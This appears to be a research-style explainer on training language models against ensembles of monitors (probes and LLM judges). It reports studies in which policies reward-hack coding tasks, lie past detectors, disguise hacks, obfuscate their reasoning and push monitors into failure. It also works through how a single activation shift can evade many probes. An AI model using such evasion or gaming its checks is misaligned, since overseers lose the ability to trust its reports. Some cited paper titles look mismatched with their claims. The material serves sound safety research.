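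The two properties can also conflict. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that making the members of an ensemble smoother made each one more robust but also made them more alike, so adversarial examples transferred between them more easily and the ensemble was weaker. It addresses this by training the corresponding layers of different members to respond to different directions in their input.

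A language model that judges text doesn't give the policy a gradient to follow, but a developer can check for similar properties by rewording known hacks. The developer can see whether edits that lower one monitor's score leave another's unchanged or raise it, and whether trivial edits change a monitor's score a lot. If they do, the policy can easily find many ways to disguise a hack from that monitor.

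A majority vote can also help against changes aimed at a single member. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if members fail independently, the chance that such a change fools the majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, if five members each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority fails 5.8% of the time. But searching for changes that fool the majority means searching for cases where members fail together, so the independence assumption no longer holds.

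### Choosing a member at random

A defender can also pick one member at random for each input. In an example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), every change fools only one of two classifiers, so any attack fails half the time. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues more generally that no fixed classifier is best against every attack, and that random mixtures can do better.

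*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) sets a limit on how much a randomized ensemble can improve on its members. If $\eta_k$ is the $k$th lowest failure rate among the members under attack, the ensemble's failure rate can't be lower than the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$. With three members that each fail 60% of the time, the limit is 20%. If the third fails 95% of the time instead, the limit is 30%, the same as for the first two alone.

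Choosing a monitor at random loses much of this advantage in reinforcement learning, because a policy is trained on average reward over many responses, whereas an attacker needs only one input to succeed. If a hack gets past two of three monitors, a randomly chosen monitor flags it a third of the time. On the coding task of Wong and colleagues, where a hack earns 3.5 before a penalty of 3 per flag, it would earn 2.5 on average. Averaging the three monitors' flags gives the same result, while penalising any flag would leave the hack with 0.5. Random choice takes less compute than averaging, because only one monitor has to run on each response, but it adds noise and doesn't lower the hack's average reward any further.

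### How a policy differs from an attacker

Training against a bundle may still work despite the record of failed defences, because a policy in training differs from an attacker in several ways. The most important is that the policy can earn reward by behaving well, whereas an attacker normally succeeds only by causing a wrong classification. This difference helps the bundle on problems the policy can often solve honestly, but not on problems where only a hack earns a high reward.

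A policy also needs a disguise that works on many prompts, whereas an attacker can tailor a change to each image. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that a reused disguise works less well than a tailored one. Without safeguards, adding the same fixed string to every harmful request made 32% of them succeed, compared with 74% for wordings optimised separately for each request. The text filter blocked every prompt that contained the fixed string and none of the separately optimised ones. However, the researchers didn't adapt the string to the filter, and training would reward a policy for varying its disguises.

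The attacker in these studies usually knows every detail of the defence and can calculate its gradient, while a policy receives only the reward for each response it writes. This makes the policy's search less efficient but doesn't reliably protect the bundle. Tramèr and colleagues found that searches that use only a model's scores, or even just its final decisions, can match gradient-based searches if they run long enough. Such searches can do better than gradient-based ones when a defence makes its gradients uninformative, so making a bundle hard to differentiate gives it no lasting protection.

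The policy faces a KL penalty that an attacker doesn't, but this penalty is often small. Suppose the starting model would use a certain disguise in one response out of 10,000. A policy that always uses it, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, from the starting model. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.09, far less than the 3 points the policy would lose if it were flagged. A weight of 0.1 raises the penalty to 0.92. A disguise that is ten times rarer adds only another 0.02 at the lower weight and 0.23 at the higher one.

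A policy has two other advantages over an image attacker. It can rewrite its whole response if the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty, while the attacker must stay close to the original image. Training also changes the network whose activations a probe reads, whereas the attacker faces a fixed network. A policy can therefore evade a probe without changing its text, as the drift in Wong and colleagues' experiments showed.

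An adaptive search is a harder test than training in some ways and an easier one in others. Training can change the activations that a bundle's probes read, so a bundle that survives a search over wordings may still fail in training. But if the policy learns honest work more easily than the disguise the search found, a bundle that failed the search may still be useful.

### Optimising against the whole bundle

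The standards for testing classifiers still apply to a bundle of monitors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive test as one designed after the defence is complete, and require a new one whenever the defence changes. A new monitor, threshold or combination rule would count as a change to the bundle. They also recommend judging the defence on each case by the most damaging test. If two tests each defeat the defence on a different half of the cases, it scores 50% on either test alone but 0% by this standard.

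Carlini and colleagues recommend, in a checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), that tests be adaptive, varied and run to convergence. Zhang and colleagues also applied an existing method for checking the test. The evaluator builds a version of the defence with a known weakness near every input, then checks whether the test finds it. The original test of *Ensemble everything everywhere* found the weakness only 60% of the time. A developer of monitors could similarly make the bundle ignore any response that contains a certain harmless phrase. If a trial training run never discovers the phrase, its failure to find other weaknesses is weak evidence that there are none.

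A developer should judge a bundle by how it performs when policies are trained against all of it. The developer fixes every monitor, threshold and weight, then trains trial policies against the combined penalty on tasks where hidden tests measure the true rate of hacking. Some of these policies should be able to hack before the trial begins, because otherwise a low rate might only mean that none of them learned how. The trials should use several random seeds and continue until the rate of hacking stops changing. The developer keeps the bundle only if it also outperforms its best single monitor in the comparison across penalty weights described earlier.

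## Passing the monitors' verdict into training

In the trials described above, a flag lowers the policy's reward. A developer can instead use the monitor's verdict to choose who labels a response or which responses to leave out of the update, or can adjust the policy's weights directly to lower the monitor's score. The more directly the verdict affects the policy, the more easily training can exploit the details of how the monitor works.

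This example reuses the four responses from the earlier explanation of GRPO. Two are failed attempts that earn 0.5 each. The other two earn 3.5 each, but one is a hack and the other is an honest solution. The table shows the advantages when the monitor flags the hack.

| What the flag does | Hack | Honest solution | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drops the response | No update | +1.41 | −0.71 |
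| Lowers its reward by 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Adds a gradient penalty and leaves the reward alone | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Dropping the hack from training keeps it from being reinforced, while lowering its reward makes the model less likely to repeat it. A gradient penalty on its own leaves the hack with a positive advantage and acts on the activations that the monitor reads. If the monitor misses the hack, all four rows match the top one.

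### Choosing who labels a response

Some training relies on preferences instead of automatic tests. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, and the policy learns from their choices. Expert labellers are expensive, so a developer can have a monitor send them only the suspicious responses and leave the rest to cheaper labellers, who are easier to fool.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a lie detector, a probe trained to recognise deceptive answers. This is the FAR experiment that the forum essay on training against monitors describes. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and simulated the labellers with a fixed rule. The rule scored the truth 1, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. A missed lie scored higher than the truth because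 the cheap labellers preferred a good lie to the truth. Under this rule, the simulated labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. With GRPO, a reward model trained on the labels scores new responses that the policy generates. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the policy learns from the original pairs and generates no responses during training.

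| Method | Detector's recall | KL weight | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Below 0.05 | About 90% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Highest tested | Close to 0% |
| DPO | 82% | Little effect | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once recall dropped below about 70–75%. The reward model had apparently learned which kinds of lie the monitor misses, and GRPO gave the policy many chances to find them. Average rewards don't explain the rise, because at a recall of 70% the labels still favour the truth in 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 70%, of pairs, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish caught lies from missed ones would reward honesty. The labels can therefore reveal a monitor's blind spots even if its score never enters the reward.

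DPO did not let the policy explore in this way, which is probably why lying increased only gradually as recall fell. The policy's deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. In GRPO, the KL penalty limited exploration by discouraging unusual wordings. With a KL weight of only 0.001, the GRPO policy answered every question with the same template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

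*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with a variant of GRPO, adjusting the KL weight during training so that models of every size moved about equally far from their starting points. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model.

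They also tried rejecting flagged responses without expert review, which worked about as well when the detector had high recall and few false alarms. But false alarms rose sharply when the detector was trained on data from a different task. In a post about the results, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that at 90% recall, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest responses, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged 43–67%. For a Llama model, the figures were 0.3% and 4–14%. If experts have to review half of the honest responses, the monitor saves little money.

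This route suits a rule that sends a response to an expert if any monitor flags it, because the expert can overturn a false alarm. If the monitors miss different lies, their combined recall could exceed the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend, even if no single monitor reaches it. If they miss the same lies, the extra monitors would mostly add to the experts' workload. Neither study tested this, since both used one monitor at a time.

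A monitor can also pick the preferred response itself. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used this method in one of the few direct comparisons of one monitor with several. Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. Probes chose the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with the average of ten, a difference of one reply on the 100 test prompts. New probes trained on the resulting models had an AUC of 0.93 after training with one probe and 0.99 after training with ten. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and warn that the results are noisy, so the experiment gives little reason to expect ten similar probes to reduce toxicity more than one.

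### Dropping flagged responses

If the trainer drops a flagged response, the policy learns nothing from it about what triggered the flag. But Wong and colleagues found that training still favours the hacks the monitor missed.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that dropping was also unreliable on a different task. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could look up the answer in a forbidden file. The researchers removed every response that opened the file before calculating the advantages, but this prevented hacking in only one of three runs. One possible reason is that dropping never makes a hack less likely, so it can't counteract other changes to the weights that happen to make hacking more common.

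Training can drop a response when any monitor in the bundle flags it, because wrongly dropping a response does less harm than wrongly penalizing it. But the good responses lost this way may not be random. If one monitor wrongly flags every solution that uses an unusual method, the policy can't learn that method, however accurate the other monitors are. On a hard problem, the dropped response may also be the only honest success in its group.

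### Lowering the reward

A reward penalty gives the policy only a little information about each response. A binary flag carries at most one bit, and the policy has to learn by trial and error which features of a response change it. Any kind of monitor can contribute, including an LLM judge or a check of the finished files, because the trainer needs only the scores. The update depends on the combined penalty, so the rule for combining the scores matters more here than with any other method.

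Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare this route with gradient penalties in the most detail. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems for 720 steps with three random seeds. The prompt described three ways to fool the tests, with an instruction not to use them. The main monitor condensed the activations from the response so far into a short summary and scored that summary for signs of hacking. A simpler monitor was a linear probe. The researchers trained both monitors on examples written by another model, before the policy had learned to hack, and then froze them.

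Passing the tests earned 4 points. Each flagged token received a penalty of 4, and a response with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens lost its points for passing. With either monitor, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the policies solved more new problems honestly than those trained without a monitor. At the end of training, both monitors still flagged nearly all of 278 stored examples of known hacks, with few false alarms.

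This result is much better than what Wong and colleagues got from a plain penalty, probably because the monitor was more accurate. On responses from a version of the model that had already learned to hack, the main monitor flagged all 278 hacks and only 14 of 275 other responses. That gives a Youden's index of 0.95, compared with 0.41 for Wong and colleagues' coding probe. The researchers also knew which exploits to prepare for. A third, cruder monitor also flagged ordinary text, and they stopped training with it at step 90 because the reward had fallen to zero.

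Fel and colleagues also succeeded with this approach. Without a monitor, their policy learned within ten updates to open the forbidden file every time. When they subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the policy almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of the problems without opening it. Honest solutions were unusually easy to learn on this task because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt.

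The researchers then gave the same models chess puzzles, along with a forbidden file that contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file 30% of the time. The model trained on the number task without a monitor opened it 99% of the time, while those trained with a monitor opened it at most 0.4% of the time. None of the models had trained on chess, so the monitor's effect extended beyond the original task.

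A probe usually reads the policy's own activations, which change during training. A developer can avoid this by passing the policy's responses through a separate, frozen model and reading the activations there. The policy can then lower the probe's score only by changing what it writes. In Fel and colleagues' tests, this worked as well as reading the policy's own activations on the number task. It worked better on chess, where the policy solved 71% of puzzles honestly instead of 48–60%. One frozen model could supply activations to every probe in a bundle with one extra pass per response. The policy could still disguise a hack in the text itself.

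Neither study combined several monitors in one penalty. Combining a probe with a judge would raise a practical problem for Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, which penalises individual tokens. A probe can show where in a response the hack occurs, but a judge often gives one score for the whole response. The developer would have to spread the judge's penalty over all the tokens, including those that aren't part of the hack, or have the judge mark the suspicious passages.

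### Sending gradients through the monitor

A probe is a simple mathematical function of the activations, so the trainer can calculate how each of the policy's weights affects its score. For a probe that reads the policy's own activations, the gradient of the average score $M$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[M]=\mathbb{E}\big[M\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta M\big].$$

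Training moves the weights against this gradient. The logarithm term makes high-scoring responses less likely, just as lowering their reward would. The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta M]$ keeps the response fixed and changes the activations that go with it. If a linear probe scores an activation $h$ as $w\cdot h+b$, this term pushes $h$ in the direction $-w$. Training therefore uses the probe's exact weights rather than trial and error.

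When Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this route, they used only the term that changes the activations, so hacks kept their full reward, as in the last row of the table of advantages. They tried four monitors with three seeds each, and hacking eventually took hold in ten of the twelve runs. By step 720, each run's own monitor raised no alarm on any of the 278 known hacks, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low, so a developer could not have told from the alarms alone which runs had failed.

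Fel and colleagues' version used both terms, so hacks also lost reward. The policy stopped opening the forbidden file, but the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hacks and on acceptable responses) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. When gradients did not pass through the probe, its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.87–0.90. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that hacking returns if hacks keep their reward, and that passing gradients through a monitor can make it much less accurate even when the hacking stops.

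In a further experiment, Fel and colleagues isolated the damage to the monitor. They trained two chat models to give fewer harmful answers, using a score from a frozen copy of each model. Adding a gradient penalty on the trained model's own activations lowered the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 for one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 for the other. They ran each version once.

More probes offer only limited protection against such changes. Suppose a bundle contains $K$ linear probes whose weight vectors all have length 1, and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, with $0\le\rho<1$. A single shift, applied to every activation, can then lower all $K$ scores by the same amount $c$, provided that $K$ is no larger than the number of activations. The shortest such shift has length

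$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

The fraction is the formula for the effective number of monitors, with cosine similarity in place of error correlation. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes had an average similarity of 0.25, which gives an effective number of 3.1. The shift needed to silence all ten would be only about 1.75 times as large as the shift needed to silence one. Even with 16 probes at right angles to each other, it would be only four times as large.

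Because this shift affects all responses equally, it gets hacks below the alarm threshold without changing how the probes rank the responses. The same kind of shift seems to have affected one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitors, which raised no alarms but still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUC of 0.99. A new threshold alone might have fixed it.

Wehner and Fritz also compared one probe with ten for this kind of training. They trained Gemma-3-1B to imitate toxic comments, which raised its rate of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With a gradient penalty, the rate rose only to 35%, whether the penalty used one probe or ten. Using the ten probes in turn gave a slightly lower rate than averaging them (35% against 39% across four penalty weights), but chance could explain the difference.

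Placing probes at different layers may not help either. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, the penalty acted at layer 19, but probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes through all the earlier layers. Gradients normally can't reach an LLM judge that reads finished text. Training against both kinds of monitor could therefore send gradients through the probes and use the judge to lower the reward, but the probes might become useless while the judge's score still looked good.

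### Frozen or retrained monitors

If a frozen monitor stops working because the activations have changed, the developer can retrain it as training continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports this approach. It used gradient penalties from probes to make models less harmful or more honest, and either froze the probes or updated them after every step. With frozen probes, the penalty on harmful answers fell to zero while the answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes reduced harmfulness much further. On a test of honesty under pressure, a model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated probe per layer, and to 0.70 and 0.75 with two kinds of multi-probe detector. On harmful requests, however, using 64 probes instead of 1 made little difference.

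The models did not always become safe in the intended way. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models, and many responses were garbled. But new linear probes trained on these models detected harmfulness about as well as probes on the original models, with AUCs of 0.85–0.90 compared with 0.88–0.89.

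The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools that developers need to audit it. Retraining the probe could make this worse, since each new version leaves the model one fewer way to represent the misbehaviour in a form that a simple probe can read. Neel Nanda, who worked on the 670-run experiment with Wong, argued in 2026 that the benefits and risks both deserve more research.

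Fel and colleagues showed how the feared outcome could arise in a small artificial network. At regular intervals, they found and removed the direction in the activations that revealed an unwanted feature. With 20 or more steps between removals, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a new linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a more flexible probe recovered the feature almost perfectly. The network was still using the feature, because its accuracy was 0.80 and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 0.65.

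The network had hidden the feature by mixing it with another one. Suppose $x$ is 1 for a hack and −1 for honest work, and $c$ is 1 or −1 depending on some unrelated property, such as whether the problem involves text. If the network stores $c$ and the product $xc$, and $c$ is 1 half the time in each group, then both stored numbers average zero in each group. A linear probe can't separate the groups, but multiplying the two numbers gives $xc\cdot c=x$.

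So far, this is mainly a theoretical risk for language models. In the toy experiment, Fel and colleagues removed the feature completely, which is harsher than applying a penalty, and they used only one seed. When they looked for the same effect in chat models trained against harmfulness probes, flexible probes beat linear ones by only 0.02–0.04 in AUC, about the same as in models trained without the penalty. A cautious developer who often retrains probes should still check with a flexible probe as well as a linear one.

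Retraining solves only part of the problem. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 steps, whether or not the probe used for training was updated. A developer who retrains one probe can't assume that older probes still work. The updates in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reused the same labelled examples. This keeps a probe up to date with changes in the activations, but teaching it to recognise a new kind of hack requires new labelled responses from the current policy. Retraining every probe in a bundle on the same examples might also make the probes more alike.

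Reading activations from a frozen model avoids much of this dispute. When Fel and colleagues used such a score as the reward, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both chat models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for gradient penalties with updated probes. The original probe kept an AUC of 0.84–0.85. But the models also refused more harmless requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10%. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

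### Comparing the routes

Lowering the reward has the best record of any method when the monitor is accurate, and it is the easiest to use with a mix of different monitors. But nearly all the evidence comes from monitors used one at a time.

| Route | Benefit | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the labeller | Experts can overturn false alarms | The reward model learns which lies escape | Cundy and Gleave: with GRPO, 8% lies at 95% recall and 93% at 57% |
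| Dropping flagged responses | False alarms waste good responses but don't punish them | Missed hacks keep their reward, and training doesn't discourage caught ones | Fel and colleagues: prevented hacking in one of three runs |
| Lowering the reward | Discourages caught hacks and works with any monitor | Training rewards disguises, and false alarms punish honest work | Ustaomeroglu and Qu: little hacking in six runs, and the monitors still worked |
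| Sending gradients through the monitor | Can change behaviour without trial and error | The monitor stops raising alarms | Ustaomeroglu and Qu: hacking took hold in ten of twelve runs, and no monitor flagged known hacks |

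## Keeping some monitors out of training to catch hidden misbehaviour

All four ways of using a monitor's verdict favour responses that the monitor doesn't flag, so low scores at the end of training don't show whether the policy became honest. To find out, a developer needs evidence that played no part in training. It can come from hidden tests, human reviewers, or a held-out monitor used only for checking. But spillover from the training monitors can affect held-out monitors too, so a held-out monitor may be useless by the time the developer consults it.

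### Why a low score means less after training

Suppose 90% of honest models pass a test and only 10% of dishonest ones do. A pass is then strong evidence of honesty, because an honest model is nine times as likely to pass as a dishonest one. If training teaches dishonest models to pass 90% of the time too, a pass no longer helps distinguish them from honest models. A failure is still informative, since training has removed most of the easy ways to fail.

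Zhou and Tao's six penalised runs all ended with a median monitor score of zero, and the average scores were no better a guide to how much the policy hacked. Among the three runs that used the cheaper version of the monitor, the one that ended in heavy hacking had the lowest average score, 0.020, while the two with much less hacking averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

### Discarding models that fail a test

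A developer can also use a test without training against it, by discarding any model that fails and starting again. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the aims the developer intended, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and nine of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of those also pass. Discarding the models that fail therefore raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%.

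Now suppose the developer instead penalises failure during training, and that a small change lets any misaligned model pass. Training makes that change, so the aligned share stays at about 10%. This figure depends entirely on the test being easy to get around. If passing required a large change, training might produce an aligned model first, as supporters of strong bundles hope.

A second test helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. If each test is right 90% of the time and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both tests misjudge a fraction $0.01+0.09\rho$ of models and both correctly judge a fraction $0.81+0.09\rho$.

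| Correlation between the tests' errors | Aligned share of models that pass both | Attempts needed per passing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 7 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 |

A second test adds nothing if it always agrees with the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three frontier judges. At that correlation, the aligned share would be 61%.

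Retrying doesn't weaken the test here, because the example treats every attempt as an independent draw. Real attempts share a starting model, a method and a team, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods produce an aligned model 20% of the time, and a 50% chance that they never do. The average chance of producing an aligned model is still 10%, and a model that passes a single test at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps retrying will eventually get a pass even if the methods never work, so the chance that the accepted model is aligned drops to 35%. If the pass comes after ten failures, the chance is 19%, because ten failures are evidence that the methods don't work.

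Retries are also a form of selection if the developer uses the test's results to decide what to change next. The forum essay quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to the multiple comparisons problem in statistics and recommends similar corrections. Millidge would scrutinise models in proportion to how many rounds of fine-tuning they have had, and would keep some tools out of training altogether, ending the whole process if they detected anything. With the simplest correction, a developer who allows ten attempts and accepts a 10% overall risk of passing a misaligned model needs a test that passes only 1% of misaligned models.

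Even a perfect filter has a side effect. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides the models that training might produce into aligned ones, misaligned ones that the monitor can detect, and misaligned ones that it can't, with probabilities $P_A$, $P_D$ and $P_U$. If training removes the detectable ones and changes nothing else, both of the remaining kinds become more likely. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of an undetectable misaligned model rises from 10% to 14%. Training might also favour aligned models over undetectable ones. If it multiplies the ratio of aligned to undetectable models by $R$, the new chance of an undetectable one is

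$$\frac{P_U}{P_U+R\,P_A},$$

which is lower than $P_U$ only if $R>1+P_D/P_A$. In this example $R$ has to exceed 1.5. If the monitor detected misbehaviour in 60% of models and only 30% were aligned, $R$ would have to exceed 3. So the more often a monitor catches separately trained models, the more cautious the developer should be about training against it, although it might seem that more examples would make the training work better.

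Discarding and restarting corresponds to $R=1$. Nobody knows what $R$ is for training against a real monitor. The essay suggests estimating it by training against some monitors and checking with others, but says the estimate might not carry over to situations the developer didn't measure. One reader objected that developers don't have enough uncorrelated monitors to make the estimate.

### Which monitors to hold out

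Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, bases the choice of which monitors to keep out of training on the order in which a model produces its behaviour. Internal activations come first, then the written reasoning, then the output. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who also trains on reasoning can still check the activations. Training on activations as well leaves nothing earlier to check. On this view, developers should train only against monitors that read the output, and keep the reasoning and activations for checking.

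A held-out monitor is a weaker check when it is the same kind of monitor as those used in training. The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training still lost much of their accuracy, and Zhou and Tao cite two studies from 2025 in which evasion carried over to probes that were not used in training. The forum essay therefore treats being held out as a matter of degree that depends on how much the held-out monitor's failures overlap with those of the training monitors.

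Schoen's ordering is a sensible default, but it assumes that training pressure on the output doesn't affect the model's reasoning or activations. Experiments testing this assumption have had mixed results.

### An experiment with judges and probes

A few dozen training runs in 2026 provide the broadest test of spillover between different kinds of monitor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems in which the reward depended on one public test, so the policy could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. Runs without hard-coding never got much above 60% on the task, which made hard-coding the better strategy. A small penalty for length favoured hard-coding slightly more. A passing program earned 1 point, and the researchers subtracted one monitor's score, scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight. The weight was either fixed at 1 or 0.5, or raised from 0 to 1 during the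 run.

The study used six monitors. Four were LLM judges: a weak one (Claude 3 Haiku) and a strong one (DeepSeek-chat), each in one configuration that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. Before training, the weak judge had an AUROC of about 0.9 and the strong one 0.99. The other two monitors were probes, one trained to detect deception in general and one trained on human-written hacks and honest solutions to these problems. Both probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text.

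The researchers tracked two quantities for every monitor, whether or not it was in the penalty:

- Suspicion is the average score that the monitor gives to hacks. If it falls, the policy is evading the monitor.
- Separation, written $d'$, is the distance between the average score for hacks and the average score for honest responses, measured in standard deviations. If it falls, the monitor has degraded.

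When both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation $d'$ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

| Monitor in the penalty | What happened to the other monitors |
|---|---|
| None | Most lost a little separation |
| Strong judge | Most separated hacks from honest work better than in runs with no penalty |
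| Weak judge | Its other configuration also became less suspicious of hacks, and the probes lost separation |
| Probe | All the judges lost a lot of separation, perhaps more than the other probe did |

These probes read a frozen model, so the policy had to write differently to lower their scores, and the new text was apparently harder for the judges to flag too. This is a problem for anyone who plans to train against activations and check with a judge. Training against judges also weakened the probes, but less. The researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of these effects.

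The strong judge stayed effective mainly because the policy almost never found a hack that the judge gave a low suspicion score. Under this judge, the policy turned to hacking only when the penalty was very small. Training can't develop a way of hiding hacks unless an early version of it already earns some extra reward, and a judge with an AUC of 0.99 leaves few such versions. In the runs where the policy did slightly lower the strong judge's suspicion scores for its hacks, the weak judge's scores fell by at least as much. A policy that has learned to fool a strong judge can therefore probably fool weaker ones too, so a weaker judge that reads the same text is a poor choice for the held-out monitor. But this is an extrapolation from small changes, since the strong judge's scores mostly fell only from 1.0 to 0.9.

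One run shows that a monitor can degrade even though the policy never evades it. The training penalty came from the weak judge that read both reasoning and output. The policy learned to repeat, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect, and the weak judge's suspicion score for hacks fell to zero. The strong judge rated these claims as suspicious, but the policy also made them when its code was correct, so honest responses began to look like hacks. For the strong judge that read the reasoning, separation fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and the AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes ended up scoring everything as suspicious, so they no longer distinguished hacks from honest work.

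Across all the runs, the monitors' suspicion levels tended to fall together more than their ability to separate misbehaviour from normal behaviour did. If this pattern holds, training is more likely to lower a held-out monitor's scores (evasion) than to weaken its ability to tell the two apart (degradation), and a new threshold could restore much of its usefulness.

The numbers behind these findings are weak. The experiment used one small model and one task, and spread a few dozen runs over many combinations of monitor and penalty, so most of the estimates have wide intervals. The main averages include only runs in which hacking exceeded 10% at some point, so the strong judge's averages come from the few runs in which it failed to keep hacking down. Some monitors also lost less separation when they were in the penalty than when they were held out, which the researchers can't explain. The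 evidence that spillover happens is much stronger than the evidence for its size in any particular pair.

### From outputs to reasoning, and from one task to another

Drori, Marks and colleagues found that the reasoning isn't always a safe place to look for misbehaviour after training on outputs, although Schoen's ordering treats it as one. In their experiments the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, yet the reasoning came to show less of the misbehaviour, through the two mechanisms described earlier.

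In an online discussion of these experiments, a critic raised several objections. The hack was so easy that the policy hardly needed to reason about it. There was only one task, which the researchers had sabotaged so that cheating was the only way to earn the reward. The penalty ignored the command that carried out the cheating and judged only what surrounded it, so it rewarded only a change of wording. Hiding the cheating also seemed to lower the pass rate, which fell by 11% when the judge's score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13.

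One of the researchers accepted the points about the design but reported a longer run of 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000. In that run the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, and the policy passed 87% of the time, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. Hiding may therefore lower the pass rate only temporarily, although this was a single run. The other objections still stand, because honest work was impossible and the cheating itself was exempt from the penalty. The experiment shows that output penalties can change the reasoning, but it can't show how often they would in ordinary training.

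A model's reasoning can also become less informative when no monitor is part of the reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports training small Qwen models on programming, mathematics and formal proof tasks, each with a loophole. Under the task reward alone, a reasoning monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on the mathematics and proof tasks. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that exploited the loophole. Adding a penalty based on the monitor's score reduced its accuracy further on all three tasks. An extra reward for a close statistical link between reasoning and output kept the monitor accurate and prevented hacking. If a reasoning monitor fails after training with a penalty, a developer therefore needs a comparison run without the penalty to tell whether the penalty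 caused the failure.

Obfuscation may also spread beyond the task where the policy learned it. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 paper by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which found that supervising only a model's outputs can teach it to obfuscate its reasoning, including on other tasks. This is a problem for a developer who applies monitors to coding tasks and then relies on the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour elsewhere. Testing the model on a new task with the same kind of monitor is also not an independent check.

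### The dispute over training against monitors

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He didn't say how large each effect is. Experiments since then suggest that the balance depends heavily on the monitor. Accurate monitors with large enough penalties have mostly produced honest policies, and weak ones have mostly produced evasion, though in small models with no plans of their own to hide. Yudkowsky was writing about systems much more capable than people, for which there is no evidence of this kind.

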